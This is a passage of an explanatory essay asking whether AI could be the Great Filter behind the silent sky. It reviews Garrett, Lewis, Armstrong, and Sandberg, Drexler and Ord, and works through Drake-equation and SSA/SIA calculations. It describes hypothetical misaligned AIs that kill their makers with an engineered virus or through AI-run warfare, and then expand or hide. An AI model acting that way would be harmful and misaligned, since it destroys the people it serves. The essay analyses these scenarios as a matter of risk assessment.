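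Thorium reactors might be much harder to find than this suggests. By Ellery's figures, the factories would use almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, while the Moon's crust contains about 10 trillion tonnes. In ten years, they would use about four billionths of it. To find traces of the reactors, we would probably have to take samples close to their sites. Missing rocket fuel would be even harder to notice. A probe that ran on helium-3 from Jupiter and could brake at its destination would use about a trillionth of the supply in the planet's upper atmosphere.

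The factories would eventually disappear from view. Ellery estimates that small impacts would destroy or bury structures on the lunar surface within 40 to 80 million years on average. Probes might also have buried objects on purpose, perhaps as gifts to compensate a later species for the resources the probes had taken, but an AI that had destroyed its own makers seems unlikely to leave gifts.

Some probes might still be working. Ellery suggests they could watch Earth from among the asteroids and repair themselves every few centuries. They would need factories and launchers for the repairs, and nobody has seen any on the Moon. But the probes could have let the old factories decay, since they could build new ones in only a few years.

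People have examined very little of the solar system closely enough to find a probe 10 meters across. Ellery thinks maps of Earth and the Moon are good enough to rule out objects of that size on the surface, but not buried ones. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has taken photographs of the Moon that show features half a meter wide. A machine-learning program picked out the Apollo 15 lander as unusual in images of its landing area, although it had been given no examples of spacecraft. Automated searches can also produce false alarms, as when an earlier method classified the "face on Mars", a natural hill, as artificial.

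Ivliev also recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and other places where small objects could survive for a long time. Finding nothing after a careful search would be better evidence against quiet expansion than the absence of glowing galaxies is.

A small probe could be here without our knowledge, but it probably would not belong to an AI that used all the resources it could reach, because Mercury and the asteroid belt are still there. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, such an AI would take Mercury apart in 31 years. If its first probe had reached the solar system at a random time in the past billion years, the chance that it arrived in the last 31, and so might not have finished, would be only about 1 in 30 million.

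## Can AI be the Great Filter, and does the silence make AI on Earth less dangerous?

If AI destroyed every technological species soon after that species built it, the sky would be silent because no species would survive long enough to produce signs we could detect. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes a version of this explanation. Garrett assumes that other civilizations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI early in their technical history. He argues that AI advances faster than spaceflight because it mainly needs data and processing power, while limited energy, weak materials and a hostile environment slow space settlement. Each civilization therefore develops superintelligent AI while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can end it.

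Garrett describes two such disasters. In the first, rival groups let AI run their weapons, and a conflict escalates faster than anyone intended, perhaps into nuclear war. This could happen before AI became superintelligent, and it could destroy the machines as well as their makers. In the second, a superintelligent AI might regard its makers as a nuisance because they use energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

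On this view, a civilization can communicate across space for only about 100 to 200 years. Garrett puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which communicating civilizations appear by how long they last. For the rate, he combines 0.1 for the astronomical factors (how many stars form each year and how many suitable planets they have) with an optimistic 0.1 for the chance that such a planet produces life, intelligence and technology. The number of civilizations in the Galaxy at any one time is then

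0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L,

which comes to one or two. With so few to hear, it is no surprise that radio searches have found nobody.

But the same figures imply that a new civilization appears every century, so about 50 million would have arisen in the past 5 billion years, nearly all of them early enough for a surviving AI to have filled the Galaxy by now. If none of them left an expanding AI behind, the chance of leaving one is probably below one in 17 million. So even if short lifetimes explain why there are few civilizations to hear today, we still need another explanation for why millions of dead ones left no machines.

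Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space and could spread through the Galaxy. He treats the absence of Type II and Type III civilizations as further evidence for a filter. This argument works only if the AI is destroyed along with its makers. A nuclear war might destroy both, but the AI would survive a virus unless it had acted before it could keep an industry going. Ivliev agrees that AI is dangerous but argues that once a civilization has both AI and autonomous industry, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least a few quiet probes. Garrett's filter would therefore have to stop almost every civilization before that point.

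Garrett hopes that settling other planets would protect a species, because the survivors of a disaster on one planet could learn from it. A commenter at Centauri Dreams objected that if people could reach a colony, a superintelligent AI would get there first. Distance helps against a plague or a nuclear war, but much less against an AI that seeks the colony's resources.

### Civilizations that outgrow our telescopes

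Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, offers a different explanation, in which civilizations survive but soon stop using any technology we could detect. Suppose a technology has to improve by a factor F between the time it becomes detectable and the time it becomes undetectable. If it doubles in capability every D years, we can detect it for

τ = D log₂ F

years. Garrett takes F to be a million, which is about 20 doublings. A civilization whose technology doubled every century would be detectable for 2,000 years. If AI reduced the doubling time to five years, this would fall to a century, and with a doubling time of one year, to two decades. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter".

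Radio on Earth has followed this pattern to some extent. Within 50 years, a few powerful broadcasting antennas gave way to billions of weak, directional devices. But an AI that used more energy every year would become easier to see, because it would have to intercept more starlight or give off more heat. Garrett recommends searching for the waste heat of large structures. His model can therefore explain why we hear no broadcasts, but not why the light of the stars around us still goes unused.

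### The killer would still be there

The main objection to an AI filter is that an AI that killed its makers and then expanded would still be visible, as Lewis had argued years earlier in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. Lewis adds that two common beliefs are in tension, namely that the filter lies ahead of us and that an expanding AI is the main danger. If the filter lies ahead, many species have reached our stage and almost none has led to anything that expands, so an expanding AI can't be what usually kills them. Few species can have reached our stage if an expanding AI is the main danger, which means most of the filter must be behind us.

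Lewis also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). One commenter there pointed out that if the filter is late and AI does not explain it, we face some unidentified danger much more likely to stop us than a runaway AI. Another suggested that every civilization might eventually run a physics experiment that wrecks its planet. Such an accident could be the filter because it would leave no machines behind.

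Stuart Armstrong summarized the argument in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014). Once someone has built advanced AI, it could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must come before that. If AI is easy to build, we may build it soon, so the filter must be behind us. The alternative is that AI is hard to build, which has become less plausible since 2014. Garrett wrote in 2025 that AI might match human abilities before the end of the decade. If it does, Armstrong's argument implies that we have already passed the filter, but not that we will keep control of the AI.

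Commenters on Armstrong's post found two weak points in his argument. The first is that if there is a Great Filter, at least one plausible belief about the path from dead matter to space colonization must be wrong, and it might be the belief that AI could easily colonize the universe. The second is that species might tend to die just before they build advanced AI. Someone replied that different species would invent things in different orders, so the deadly invention would have to come directly before superintelligence nearly every time. The same person suggested that AI-powered weapons could be such an invention, which would fit Garrett's account of a war.

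Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and others have made the same objection as Lewis, that if AI routinely replaced its makers, the Galaxy should be dotted with Dyson swarms. Defenders of the AI filter reply that a superintelligence might leave a "dark planet" because it preferred to run cold, hide or explore virtual worlds. These are versions of the hidden and stay-at-home AIs discussed earlier. For them to explain the silence, nearly every AI would have to behave in one of these ways.

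A newer suggestion is that AI stalls before it can expand. Models trained on the output of other models can get worse, and a civilization that relied on them might fill its store of knowledge with errors. But to explain the silence, something else would also have to stop the AI's makers from expanding, since they could presumably go back to designing spacecraft themselves.

### What the silence limits

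Suppose that N earlier species arose where we could have seen the results by now, and that each independently had a probability p of producing a visible expander. The chance of silence is the familiar

(1 − p)^N.

The table shows this chance for p = 0.01. The last column gives the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of silence.

| Earlier species in view (N) | Chance of silence if p = 0.01 | Largest p with a 5% chance of silence |
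|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.3% |
| 50 million (from Garrett's figures) | Practically 0 | 0.000006% |

As before, the silence limits only a product, here Np, to at most about 3. Estimating p, the figure that matters for AI on Earth, requires a value for N from other evidence.

Fast expanders weaken the limit because we can see fewer of them. If 1,000 species arose at about the same time and their AIs travelled at 99% of the speed of light, only about 30 would be close enough for light from the expansion to have reached us but too far away for the AIs to have arrived. With p = 0.01, there is a 74% chance that we would see no AIs from those 30. Any AIs from the other 970 would already have reached us, and what our survival tells us about them depends on whether we use the SSA or the SIA.

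Quiet expanders have a similar effect. If 1,000 species each had a 1% chance of producing an expander, the chance of silence would be 0.00004 if we could detect every expander, but 0.37 if we could detect only one in ten. An AI that stays at home, or breaks down soon after killing its makers, does not count toward p, so p could be zero even if AI had killed every species that built it.

### There may have been nobody to build an AI

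Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that we shouldn't be surprised if N, the number of civilizations, is zero. People usually estimate N by multiplying one best guess for each factor. This treats the guesses as certain, which can produce an enormous error.

The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average, 0.1, for all nine, a star has a one in a billion chance of producing a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the galaxy has a 21% chance of being empty, because several factors can easily be small at once. The silence seemed almost impossible only because the first calculation replaced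 each uncertain factor with its average.

The real factors are far more uncertain than this. Nobody knows how often life starts on a suitable planet, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the uncertainty could span more than 200 powers of ten. They model the rate as a bell curve over powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 50. They center it on one origin of life per planet, a choice that favors a crowded Galaxy. The table shows their estimates of how likely we are to be alone, before and after various kinds of evidence.

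| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in the WISE survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that civilizations settle the Galaxy if they arise, so it can't be used as evidence against the view that they all die first. The other rows don't assume this, and they still give a probability above 50% that we are alone in the Galaxy.

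If the silence means that one of the factors is smaller than we thought, it is probably the one we knew least about. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord take into account that there is no civilization within 59 light-years, their median estimate of the chance that life starts on a suitable planet falls by a factor of about 200,000, while their median estimate of how long civilizations last falls by only about half. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. This would change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven powers of ten.

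### "No alien AI, so AI is safe"

The forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that we are unlikely to be the only technological civilization whose signs could have reached us, and that AIs seeking unlimited resources would be visible. Since we see none, it concludes that we have no good reason to worry about such AIs, though we have plenty of reason to worry about whatever else is stopping other civilizations. A commenter asked why the silence doesn't suggest instead that we are alone. The post relies on the Copernican principle, that our position is probably not special. But if only one planet in the observable universe had ever produced a technological species, that species would still find itself on that planet and see no one else.

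A small model shows how much the conclusion depends on N. Suppose we start with equal confidence in three theories about species that reach our stage:

- **Makers expand.** Half of all species spread through space with AI that serves them.
- **Misaligned AI expands.** Half of all species lose control of an AI, which then spreads through space.
- **Almost nothing expands.** Only one species in 200 leads to any expansion. The rest die in wars or plagues, or at the hands of an AI that dies with them, or they simply stay at home.

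The table shows how confident we should be in each theory after seeing an empty sky. N is now the expected number of earlier species in view, so it can be less than one. Where N is uncertain, we treat every power of ten in its range as equally likely before looking at the sky.

| What we assume about N | Makers expand | Misaligned AI expands | Almost nothing expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the sky | 33% | 33% | 33% |
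| Between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁹ | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| Between 1 and 10⁹ | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| Exactly 1,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 100% |
| Between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁹, using the SIA | 1% | 1% | 98% |

If N could be far below one, the silence hardly changes the risk of a takeover by an expanding AI. Our confidence in the theory that misaligned AI expands falls only from 33% to 31%. Under that theory, half of all species lose control of their AI, so the risk of such a takeover on Earth falls from about 17% to 16%. Someone who is sure that there have been 1,000 earlier species can practically rule out such a takeover, but must also practically rule out a future in which people spread through space. The first two theories are always equally likely because a swarm looks the same whoever built it. So we can never learn from the silence whether a species that builds powerful AI is more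 likely to keep control of it or lose it.

AI on Earth would not be safe just because almost nothing expands across space. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would be just as bad for us as one that went on to fill the Galaxy. The experience of other species might also be a poor guide to our own risk, because their AI could be very different from ours.

Lewis thought that the silence should substantially reduce how much of the risk to humanity we attribute to AI, but noted one most important exception. If intelligent life is almost impossibly rare, the sky would look the same to us even if such life had only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. Hassabis rejects AI as the explanation for the silence but doesn't conclude that AI is safe. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he declines to put a number on the risk that humanity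 will destroy itself, but calls it "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He thinks research on the risks needs about ten times as much effort.

### "The silence means that AI will kill us"

Sandberg told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast, that the question behind the 2018 paper was "does the silence of the sky foretell our doom?" The worry predates the paper. In *Where Are They?*, Nick Bostrom hopes that probes will find no life on Mars, because, as Hanson argued, life that arose independently there would suggest that the early steps are easy.

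The alarming argument about AI depends on three claims: many species reach our stage, nearly all of them die out soon afterwards, and AI is what kills them. The silence gives little support to the first claim, because life being rare would explain it just as well. Even if we accept the first claim, the second doesn't follow, since species might survive without spreading into space.

The third must overcome Lewis's objection. Only an AI that fails to expand could be the Great Filter, and it would have to be extraordinarily reliable at destroying civilizations. On Garrett's figures, if AI destroyed 99% of civilizations and itself along with them, 500,000 others would still have had the chance to expand. A disaster that depends on politics, such as a war between AI-controlled armies, seems unlikely to happen to almost every species, because their histories would differ. A technical obstacle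 that made every AI break down might be reliable enough, but it would not by itself kill the AIs' makers.

Garrett concludes from his proposal that governments should regulate AI strictly and soon. The case for regulation doesn't depend on the silence, because if there are good reasons to think that AI could kill everyone on Earth, they apply whether or not AI has destroyed a civilization anywhere else.

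### What would a failed search tell us about survival?

The last row of the table is so gloomy because of Olson and Ord's rule for the SIA, from *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*. The rule divides the initial probability of each value of q by q, where q is the share of species at our stage that go on to expand. Their derivation shows why a better search of the sky would not help.

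Let γ be the rate at which species reach our stage. The number of species that find themselves in our position, in an unoccupied region and with no expander in sight, is proportional to

γe^(−cγq).

c depends on how fast expanders travel and how thorough the search has been. Olson and Ord initially treat every power of ten of γ as equally likely, over a very wide range. Adding up the expression over all these rates gives 1/(cq). A more thorough search that finds nothing increases c equally for every q, so the relative probabilities of different values of q stay the same. An empty sky that seems to require q to be half as large could equally well mean that species like ours are half as common.

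Detecting expanders would not change the estimate of q either, for the same reason. If a survey found one, we could work out its speed from the shape of the region it had filled, but we still wouldn't know how many species had failed for each one that succeeded. Under these assumptions, searching other galaxies can't reveal our chances of survival, however good telescopes become.

Humanity's own successful expansion would cancel the SIA's pessimism, but Olson and Ord note that this evidence would come too late to guide us.

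The pessimism applies only to obstacles that prevent expansion, such as an AI that kills its makers and then breaks down. So the argument raises the estimated risk from AIs that would break down and, as in the table, lowers it for AIs that would expand.

Olson and Ord also predict from the SIA that spacecraft will turn out to be surprisingly slow, so evidence about spacecraft speeds bears on the pessimistic estimate of our survival. If engineers find that spacecraft can travel between galaxies at a large fraction of the speed of light, something in the model or in the SIA is probably wrong, and the estimate loses its support. If high speeds look less and less practical, we should take the estimate more seriously.
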